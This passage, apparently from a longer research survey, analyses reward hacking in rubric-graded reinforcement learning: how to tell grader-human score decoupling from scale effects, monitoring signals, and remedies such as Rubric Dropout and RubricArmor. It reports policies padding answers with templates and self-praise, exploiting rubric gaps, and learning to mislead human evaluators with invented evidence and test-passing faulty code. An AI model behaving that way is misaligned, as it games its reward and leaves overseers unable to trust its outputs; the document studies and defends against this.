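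Using the same model as policy and grader does not seem to determine whether human raters see an improvement. Pan and colleagues thought that it contributed to the inflated essay scores, but Goel and colleagues also used one model for both roles, and experts still saw an improvement. In the essay experiment, the writer could read the rubric, its scores and the grader's advice. The policy that wrote research plans could read none of these. Its grader started out as the same model but had a list of requirements, taken from a finished paper, that the policy lacked.

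Short training can't fully explain the successes either. Weng and colleagues trained for about 800 steps, compared with 450 in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, although steps in different setups are not equivalent. The quality of the starting model may matter more. Of the four policies Weng and colleagues trained, people assessed the one with the lowest average benchmark score. Its score on the newer version of Arena-Hard rose from only 2.7 to 4.1 out of 100. When a model's answers are often incomplete or off the subject, a rubric can reward many real improvements, and people will notice them. A model that already answers well has less room for real improvement, so more of any rise in its score may come from exploiting the grader.

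None of these studies varied these features one at a time and asked people to rate the results, so the features' separate effects remain unknown.

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can also hide a decline. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score fell after its peak but ended well above its starting point, so this comparison would have shown a clear success. Likewise, a policy that experts prefer to its starting model for 70% of goals could have been better 100 steps earlier.

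The time needed to collect human ratings at several training checkpoints depends on the study's design. Repeating Goel and colleagues' 225-hour comparison at five checkpoints would take more than 1,100 hours of experts' time. Pan and colleagues' method is easier to extend because raters score one text at a time against a rubric instead of comparing two. Their raters scored 920 revised essays from two models three times each, for a total of 2,760 ratings. A training study that collected three ratings per response on 100 prompts at six checkpoints would need 1,800, about two-thirds as many.

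## What a growing gap between scores and human ratings shows

If a developer collects human ratings at several checkpoints and the grader's scores exceed them by a growing margin, the policy may have begun to exploit the grader. But the gap can also grow while the answers improve. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to check which way the scores and the ratings are each moving, and then rule out several explanations more ordinary than exploitation.

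### Direction matters more than size

A constant bias in the grader, however large, can't make its scores rise while human ratings fall. Suppose people and the grader score the same answers from 1 to 10, and the grader always gives 2 points more than people do. If the average human rating falls by a point, the grader's average falls by a point too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to two model judges whose scores rose together and then diverged. The paper interprets only the directions of the two curves, not the size of the gap between them.

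| Grader's average | Human average | Gap | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 2 → 2 | Better answers, constant bias |
| 8.5 → 10 | 5 → 6 | 3.5 → 4 | Better answers, different scales |
| 7 → 8 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 3 | Decoupling |
| 7 → 8 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 4 | Decoupling, with quality falling |

A gap of 4 can therefore accompany better answers or worse ones.

The argument rules out only a constant bias. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference judge's errors may change as the policy changes. Human raters' errors may change too. For example, raters may start to skim if answers triple in length.

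A real gap between the grader's scores and human ratings shows grader error alone only if people rate with the same rubric as the grader, as they did in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues.

### A difference in scale

In the second row of the table, the grader's score is 1 + 1.5 × the human rating. The gap is therefore 1 + 0.5 × the rating, which widens whenever the answers get better. Nothing has gone wrong in this case, because the gap widens only as a result of the grader using more of the scale than people do.

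Rank correlation helps to test this explanation by measuring how closely the grader's scores and the human ratings agree on the order of answers from the same checkpoint. Stretching a scale doesn't change the order, so if nothing else has changed, the correlation should be about the same at every checkpoint. If some answers have begun to use a trick that only the grader rewards, they will move up the grader's ranking but not the human one, and the correlation will fall.

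*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tests separately whether a model judge ranks responses in the same order as human raters and whether it gives them similar scores. Three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. On rank correlation, the judge did slightly better than a human rater (0.831 against 0.822). On Krippendorff's alpha, which also penalizes differences in the scores themselves, it did slightly worse (0.786 against 0.807). The researchers concluded that they could use the judge to follow changes during training but not to measure absolute harm. These figures combine responses from different stages of training, so they don't show whether agreement changed as training went on.

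Rank correlation can miss exploitation. If every answer uses the trick and gains the same undeserved points, their order doesn't change. The correlation can also fall without any exploitation, when the answers become so similar in quality that small differences of opinion determine their order.

The developer should therefore also compare answers from different checkpoints that people rated equally. If the grader has only stretched the scale, an answer that people rated 6 will get a 10 from the grader whether it comes from early or late in training. If late answers rated 6 score higher than early ones, the grader has become more generous to the new kind of answer. This comparison needs several human ratings per answer. With only one, an early answer rated 6 is more likely to be a weak answer that was rated too high, and a late one is more likely to be a good answer that was rated too low,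 so their scores would differ even with a consistent grader.

A high correlation before training is also a poor forecast of what will happen to human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human-rated quality as

gain ≈ A√d + B·d

where d is the KL divergence from the starting distribution. A is proportional to the correlation between scores and ratings. B depends on how good the answers are at the extremes of the grader's scale, so two graders with the same correlation can have different values of B and lead to different results. The researchers estimated A and B from items that several people had rated. On other items, the two terms together predicted the gain better than A alone.

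These forecasts cover only gentle optimization, up to d = 0.1. Picking the better of two answers moves a policy about 0.19, which is outside that range. In a small DPO experiment, the real gain was about half what the idealized model gave at the same distance. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off, and Choi and colleagues warn against reading it as a prediction that quality will eventually fall.

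### Drifting raters and changing prompts

Raters' standards can change over a long project. If people rate early answers in March and late ones in June, they may be stricter by June, which would lower the later ratings even if the answers were equally good. The simplest precaution is to save the answers, shuffle them and have people rate them all at the end, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If the ratings can't wait, the developer can include the same set of old answers in every round, because any change in the ratings of those answers must come from the raters.

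*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a labeling procedure worth copying. Five of the researchers labeled 120 answers from before, around and after the start of hacking, marking whether a planted habit such as self-praise was absent, emerging or dominant in each. They first practiced on separate examples, then labeled the shuffled answers independently, without seeing the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 of the 120 answers, and all but one of the disagreements were between neighboring labels. Raters would probably agree less often about overall quality, which is harder to judge than the presence of a known habit.

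A change in the prompts can imitate decoupling exactly. Suppose that on easy prompts both people and the grader give an average of 7, while on hard prompts people give 4 and a vague rubric lets the grader give 8. The policy never changes, but the share of easy prompts falls from 75% to 50%:

| Easy prompts | Grader's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.25 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5.5 |

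A developer who takes the grader's scores from the training log could easily end up comparing averages over different mixes of prompts. If training discards prompts on which all the answers score the same, as *DAPO* proposes, the mix behind the logged average changes as the policy learns. Using one fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint and comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

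People and the grader should also score the same answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), small policies learned to solve school mathematics problems, with a language model's verdict as the reward. After 50 steps with one judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers had risen by 13 percentage points for one policy and 23 for another. When the policies always chose the most likely next token, their accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the policies already gave when they chose the most likely tokens. A developer who compared scores for one kind of answer with human ratings for the other could mistake the resulting gap for a problem with the grader.

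### Ratings at the top of the scale

If people already give most answers 5 out of 5, their ratings have little room to rise. A grader with a finer scale may still give higher scores for real improvements, so the gap can widen without the model exploiting the grader.

To check for a ceiling in the ratings, the developer can count how many answers get the top rating at each checkpoint. If the share is large, people can compare early and late answers to the same prompt, since they may prefer one of two answers that both deserve a 5. A ceiling can make human ratings level off but can't make them fall, so a clear drop has another cause.

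The grader's scores can also reach a ceiling. Once nearly every answer gets full marks, the gap may stop growing even if the answers are still getting worse.

### How many ratings it takes

The difference between the grader's score and the human rating varies from answer to answer. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 2, and a developer wants to know whether its average has changed by 0.5 points between two checkpoints. For an 80% chance of detecting such a change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of answers needed at each checkpoint is

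n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that the two samples are independent. Detecting a change of 0.25 points would take four times as many answers, about 1,000 at each checkpoint.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce the number needed. If the differences for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, about 125 prompts are enough.

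For the same number of ratings, rating more answers gives a more precise average than rating each answer several times. Suppose half of the variance in ratings comes from disagreement among raters. Collecting three ratings per answer instead of one would reduce the answers the developer needs at each checkpoint from 250 to about 170, but double the ratings to about 500. One rating per answer is therefore cheaper for comparing averages, though some answers need more than one so that the developer can measure how well the raters agree.

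A significant increase in the gap is not enough to show decoupling, because a difference in scale would also produce one. The developer also has to examine the change in human ratings, and failing to detect a rise doesn't prove that there was none. Wang tested each policy on 200 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The largest average gain in accuracy under any judge was 3.7 points, so Wang doesn't rule out small improvements. A confidence interval is more informative than "no significant change." If the interval for the change in ratings runs from −0.1 to +0.1, improvement has probably almost stopped, but an interval from −0.8 to +0.8 is too wide to show whether it has.

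### When people miss the same errors

A small gap does not prove that training is going well, because the policy may have learned to satisfy people without giving them better answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known correct answers so they could measure human approval and correctness separately.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using either a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments or a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. In the other task, a different model wrote Python programs and earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in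 a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the programmers had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accepted.

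| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators did worse than chance at judging outputs from the policy trained with the task-specific reward model. They put in as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

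A developer who compared the reward only with human approval would have seen both rise and might have concluded that training was working. Finding the problem required checking the answers against the answer key.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the question-answering setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. In the critics' reruns, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

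The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer policy with a longer context window and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They also tested the newer policy, still reasoning before it answered, with shortened passages for the policy and none for the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the original decline in accuracy also depended on the older model or some other detail of the setup.

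Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found a milder form of the same fault in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention this choice. Its results are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

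They are better evidence that human approval can rise without answers becoming more correct when the reward can't detect errors. A rubric grader may have a similar problem if a criterion asks for "an accurate explanation" without giving the facts. In one of Wang's examples, a policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer, and a person in a hurry might have accepted it too.

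To test for this, a developer can include some questions with known answers at every checkpoint and measure how often raters accept wrong ones. If that rate rises, the human ratings are no longer a reliable standard. Where no answer key exists, the developer can instead have a few experts check a subset of the answers with no time limit.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Human ratings are too expensive to collect every few training steps, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. This measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt.

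At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric and writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

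This is useful because the policy's answers score much higher on the rubric when it can see the criteria. Even before training, the reference panel gave such answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, higher than any trained policy scored without seeing the rubric. Their quality also stayed fairly stable during training with the weak grader, so they provided a steady target.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off usually correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is a stricter test. The peaks were within 100 steps of each other in every run. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing or reversed partway through training, while the training score kept rising almost to the end.

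A developer could therefore save checkpoints and keep the one where the gap is closest to zero. Across three policy sizes trained on medical prompts with the weak grader, the checkpoint chosen this way scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best panel score. The checkpoint with the highest training score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

However, the measure follows the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the runs with the strong grader, the gap kept closing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. A developer could use the measure to see when a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the criteria, but not to check whether meeting them improves the answers.

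### An agent that reads the training log

The CHERRL researchers built a language-model agent that looks for reward hacking in the training log. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers to identify a pattern that may have spread, counts how often the pattern appears at different steps, and then searches more closely around the point where the count began to rise sharply.

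They tested it on the six runs in which a planted habit had taken hold:

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| VerInstruct, "empower" and related words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, closing wishes | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
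| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the three-part format, which spread slowly and had no clear starting point. Four of the six fell within the reference range, and the other two missed it by 5 and 6 steps. General-purpose coding agents with the same data had average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed the hacking in three runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. The specialized agent cost about five cents per run.

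The agent dated changes more accurately than it identified them. In the run that rewarded closing phrases, it identified the problem as growing length, although its evidence included the phrase "feel free." In a development run with a different underlying model, however, it correctly noticed the "empower" habit but dated it to step 631, over 500 steps late. It had compared little besides the first and last checkpoints, a mistake that a person reading the log could also make.

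All six test runs contained hacking, so the CHERRL study does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Two other runs, in which the planted habit never spread, would have been a natural test of this. Each test run also had only one planted habit, which was visible in the wording or layout of the answers. An increase in subtle factual errors would be much harder to find by comparing text.

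Either signal can help a developer decide which checkpoints people should rate. For example, if the self-internalization gap peaks at step 250 and the agent reports a new habit at step 300, the developer could have people rate 250 answers from each of steps 200, 300 and 450. That would take 750 ratings, far fewer than rating every saved checkpoint would take.

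## Trials of remedies

Going back to a checkpoint from before decoupling keeps the earlier gains but gives up further improvement. Researchers have tried to make longer training worthwhile by changing which criteria count at each step, rewriting the rubric, or correcting the grader with new expert feedback. Language models judged nearly all of the results.

### Dropping criteria at random

Before testing a method called Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without it, using medical prompts from RubricHub and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the policy answered the 1,000 questions in HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. Both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored these answers. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini.

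Both scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers climbed to 72%. A second run, on science prompts, went much worse, with the reference score on ResearchQA questions falling from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. By then every science answer ran to the length limit, and the policy was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

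Yang and colleagues suspected that such templates spread because a criterion earns the same points at every step, so Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. The method is named after dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The grader still judges all the criteria in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

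All the answers to a prompt must be graded on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Suppose each answer to the burn question were graded on a different pair. Answer A, the best, might be graded on seeing a doctor and on butter or ice, and score 4/7, or 0.57. Answer D, the worst, might be graded on seeing a doctor and on a clean dressing, and score 3/5, or 0.60. D would score higher only because its criteria were easier. A shared pair can also favor D on a particular step, but these reversals average out over many steps. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping half the criteria halves each answer's average lead over its group.

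Dropout makes a lead less steady when it depends on fewer criteria. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If dropout removes each criterion half the time, both leads average 5 points, but the first is either 10 or 0, while the second usually stays between about 3 and 7. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they regard this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. A real improvement that satisfies only one criterion would get an equally noisy reward, while a template that satisfies many would get a steadier one.

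The table gives the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had set in.

| Test and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
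| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical gain is uncertain because it comes from one run of the 4-billion-parameter policy, and a second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. Most of the other figures also come from single runs, but the science results are more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes.

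Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the largest science policy, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak when training dropped half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Both dropout runs ended near 53%, 7 points above the untreated run but far below the 67.5% it had reached around step 200. Stopping the untreated run at that point would have improved the final score by about three times as much as dropout did. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

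Ordinary dropout also works poorly when several criteria in a rubric cover the same point. One RubricHub rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, has three criteria about the upper age limit. If dropout removes each of them half the time, all three disappear together on only one step in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria in advance and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and policy size. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and averaging the two runs of each method reduces it to less than a point.

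The researchers also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. The medical policy's average reference score fell to 27.0%, compared with 28.2% in the run without a remedy. The researchers suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit these same criteria. They tested only a simplified version of POW3R in a single run, so the result is weak evidence about the full method.

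### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric's writer forgot. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such omissions before training begins. In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of France, and an answer names Paris but puts it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the city's name gives this answer full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone, then repeats these steps:

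1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. The grader checks whether the answer gets full marks.
3. If it does, a judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. If the judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric.
5. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

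The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. GPT-4.1-mini did the grading, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did everything else.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. The original rubrics favored the better answer 70.1% of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The best competing method, the repeated refinement from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so most of the benefit came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

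Because the search uses the grader, an attack can succeed when the grader gives too much credit as well as when the rubric omits something. In the first case, the repair may spell out a criterion that the grader had been applying too loosely. Consistent with this, the gains on two of the three groups of answer pairs were largest with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest grader tested.

The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the results. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were:

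| Policy | Before training | Original rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

RubricArmor led by 1.5 points on the first policy but by only 0.3 on the last, a margin that a second training run could easily reverse. The trained policies also did best on HealthBench-Hard, where physicians wrote the criteria. The 7-billion-parameter policy's average score across five aspects of quality rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method.

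Yang, Zhang and colleagues take these results as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. But with 128 prompts per update and three passes through the data, each policy received only about 47 updates. In the untreated medical run with Qwen3-8B, the reference score did not peak until about step 240. Steps are hard to compare across different setups, but runs this short probably can't show whether the repaired rubrics would still reduce reward hacking under longer training.

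### How easily a determined attacker beats a rubric

RubricArmor finds only the defects that its attacker can find. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a separate stress test for generated rubrics. It uses 169 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

The answer to one question had to be a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no such probability and no trials of whether the drug prevents infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%," reasoning that the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An attacker model that had read the rubric gave this answer and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the evidence did not allow an estimate scored 36.

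In the full test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, and Claude Opus 5 writes an answer to exploit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 then checks the attacking answer against a certificate, a list of the claims that the evidence does and doesn't permit. An attack succeeds if its answer scores at least as high as the honest one while violating the certificate.

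Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. All 45 attacks on rubrics that followed the certificates failed, partly because the certificate also determines whether an attack counts.

Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the difficult questions, the success rate fell from 67% to 49% with Claude Sonnet 5 as the writer, from 36% to 22% with Claude Opus 5, and from 42% to 36% with a version of GPT-5.6. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

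The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept 45 attacking answers and their scores fixed and changed only that model. The success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a check against human labels, 38 of 40 verdicts agreed, but a sample of 40 is too small to settle which model is right about the disputed cases.

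No policy trained on these rubrics, so the test can't show how often training would find the same weaknesses. The attacker could read the rubric, while a policy has to discover what earns points by trial and error, but a policy gets thousands of tries. The benchmark is best suited to comparing rubric writers under a fixed checking procedure. It includes 48 answerable questions to catch rubrics that simply reward refusing to answer.

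### Writing new criteria during training

A rubric revised before training can still miss behavior that appears only later. In Online Rubrics Elicitation, Rezaei and colleagues add criteria while the policy trains. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from either the starting model or the previous step's policy. o3-mini lists important differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original rubric before grading.

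Comparing the policy with an earlier version is a sensible way to catch habits that training has just introduced, because the earlier version's answers will lack them. One new criterion, for example, required an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration." But the method fails if o3-mini rates a new habit as an improvement, because the new criterion will then reward that habit.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They trained it separately on general and expert prompts, and the last column of the table comes from the expert run.

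| Training rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

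The last row uses the policy's previous step for comparison. Adding criteria from pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over the human-written rubrics alone, but by 2.4 points once the benchmark controlled for length. A fixed set of general criteria did almost as well on the length-controlled measure and used far fewer resources. Using the starting model for comparison gave a slightly higher length-controlled win rate, 31.5%. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't depend on a judge, but it amounts to about four of the test's 198 questions.

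People only wrote the original rubrics and labeled the sample answers that the researchers used to choose a grader. Language models judged the trained policies' open-ended answers.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) goes further and bases the whole rubric on the answers. A generator model reads all the answers in a group and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria about how they differ. A second model, which never changes, applies the criteria. The method is meant to avoid ties, which become more common as a policy's answers grow more alike.

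The generator also learns by reinforcement. Part of its reward for each criterion is

share of answers that pass × share that fail

averaged over the criteria according to their weights. With eight answers, a criterion that four pass earns 0.25, one that seven pass earns 0.11, and one that all eight pass earns nothing. On its own, this reward would encourage criteria that separate answers by trivial features, or even favor the worse ones. The generator therefore earns a second reward when its criteria also put a separate, already ranked set of answers to the same prompt in the right order.

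The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several kinds of reward, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the results:

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Reward model, 27 billion | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Fixed rubrics, 235-billion-parameter writer | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
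| DynamicRubric, 8-billion-parameter writer | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric beat the fixed rubrics on all four benchmarks. The fixed rubrics are a harder baseline than the 70-billion-parameter reward model, which barely helped. GPT-4.1 gave consistent results as a second judge. However, the two rubric methods differ in training as well as in when they write the criteria. The researchers trained DynamicRubric's writer on ranked answers, but not the writer of the fixed rubrics, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing the answers from the benefit of that training.

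A second round of training tested more directly whether updating the rubric generator helps. The researchers continued training the policy with either the old generator or one updated on the policy's latest answers. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four benchmarks.

DynamicRubric concentrates on differences between answers, as POW3R does, but had much better results. One possible reason is that DynamicRubric writes new criteria, while POW3R can only reweight existing ones, which the policy may already have learned to exploit. But the two trials also used different tests. The DynamicRubric results don't include a comparison of a grader's score with a reference score throughout training, so they show better policies but not whether the two scores later decoupled.

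DynamicRubric is also the only remedy here with evidence from a large number of real users. Tencent tested a model trained with it against the model then generating AI answers in WeChat Search. Total searches, time spent and positive user behavior all rose by statistically significant amounts, though Tencent withheld the figures. The new model now handles all AI answers there, tens of millions of requests a day. Other differences between the two production models could have contributed to the increases, and time spent may reflect an answer's length as well as its usefulness.

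### Going back to an expert

All the methods above leave the grader unchanged. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, correct it during training. They train a policy against a weak grader until the policy's score from an expert begins to fall. They then stop, collect the expert's written feedback on fresh answers, update the grader and resume training.

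The "expert" was a stronger language model. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 gave the feedback. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the feedback. The grader and the policy started as the same model.

To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Longer training made the answers nearly alike, so the researchers stopped the runs before this went too far and counted the gain up to that point as 100%. The table gives the share of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

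| Method | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, stopped before the decline | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric rewritten from feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric required little expert feedback but had limited benefit. For plans, it worked no better than keeping the original grader and stopping training in time. For stories, nearly all the gain came before the second rewrite. After that, the policy soon got close to full marks, but the stories did not improve further. Each rewrite used expert feedback on only 10 answers. Most of the roughly 3,000 judgments in the story experiment were used to choose among candidate rubrics and to check whether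 quality had begun to fall.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The fine-tuned graders were robust enough that the researchers updated them every few hundred steps instead of waiting for quality to decline. The expert's written feedback was essential. With a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores, quality fell within 200 steps of every update, even though that grader had as much data as the best story grader.

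Ye and Benton also found that a policy was hard to repair once it had learned to exploit its grader, so it is worth spending some of the budget on frequent checks. They recommend choosing graders whose scores correlate better with the expert's, but in later rounds with rewritten rubrics, the expert's score sometimes fell even while the correlation was positive.

Collecting the judgments from human experts would take considerable time. The lightest fine-tuning for stories began with 3,000 judgments and added 1,500 at each update. If a person took 10 minutes to read a story and explain a score, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours, more than twice the expert time in Goel and colleagues' study of research plans.

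The results may also be too favorable, because the same expert model supplied the feedback and measured the improvement. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with graders that had copied a reference judge's reasoning learned to mislead that judge. The fine-tuned graders here also copied the expert's reasoning, so their policies may have learned to mislead the expert. A blind comparison by people, or at least by an unrelated model, would show whether the stories and plans had improved. Each method also had only one or two training runs.

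### Confining a detected hack

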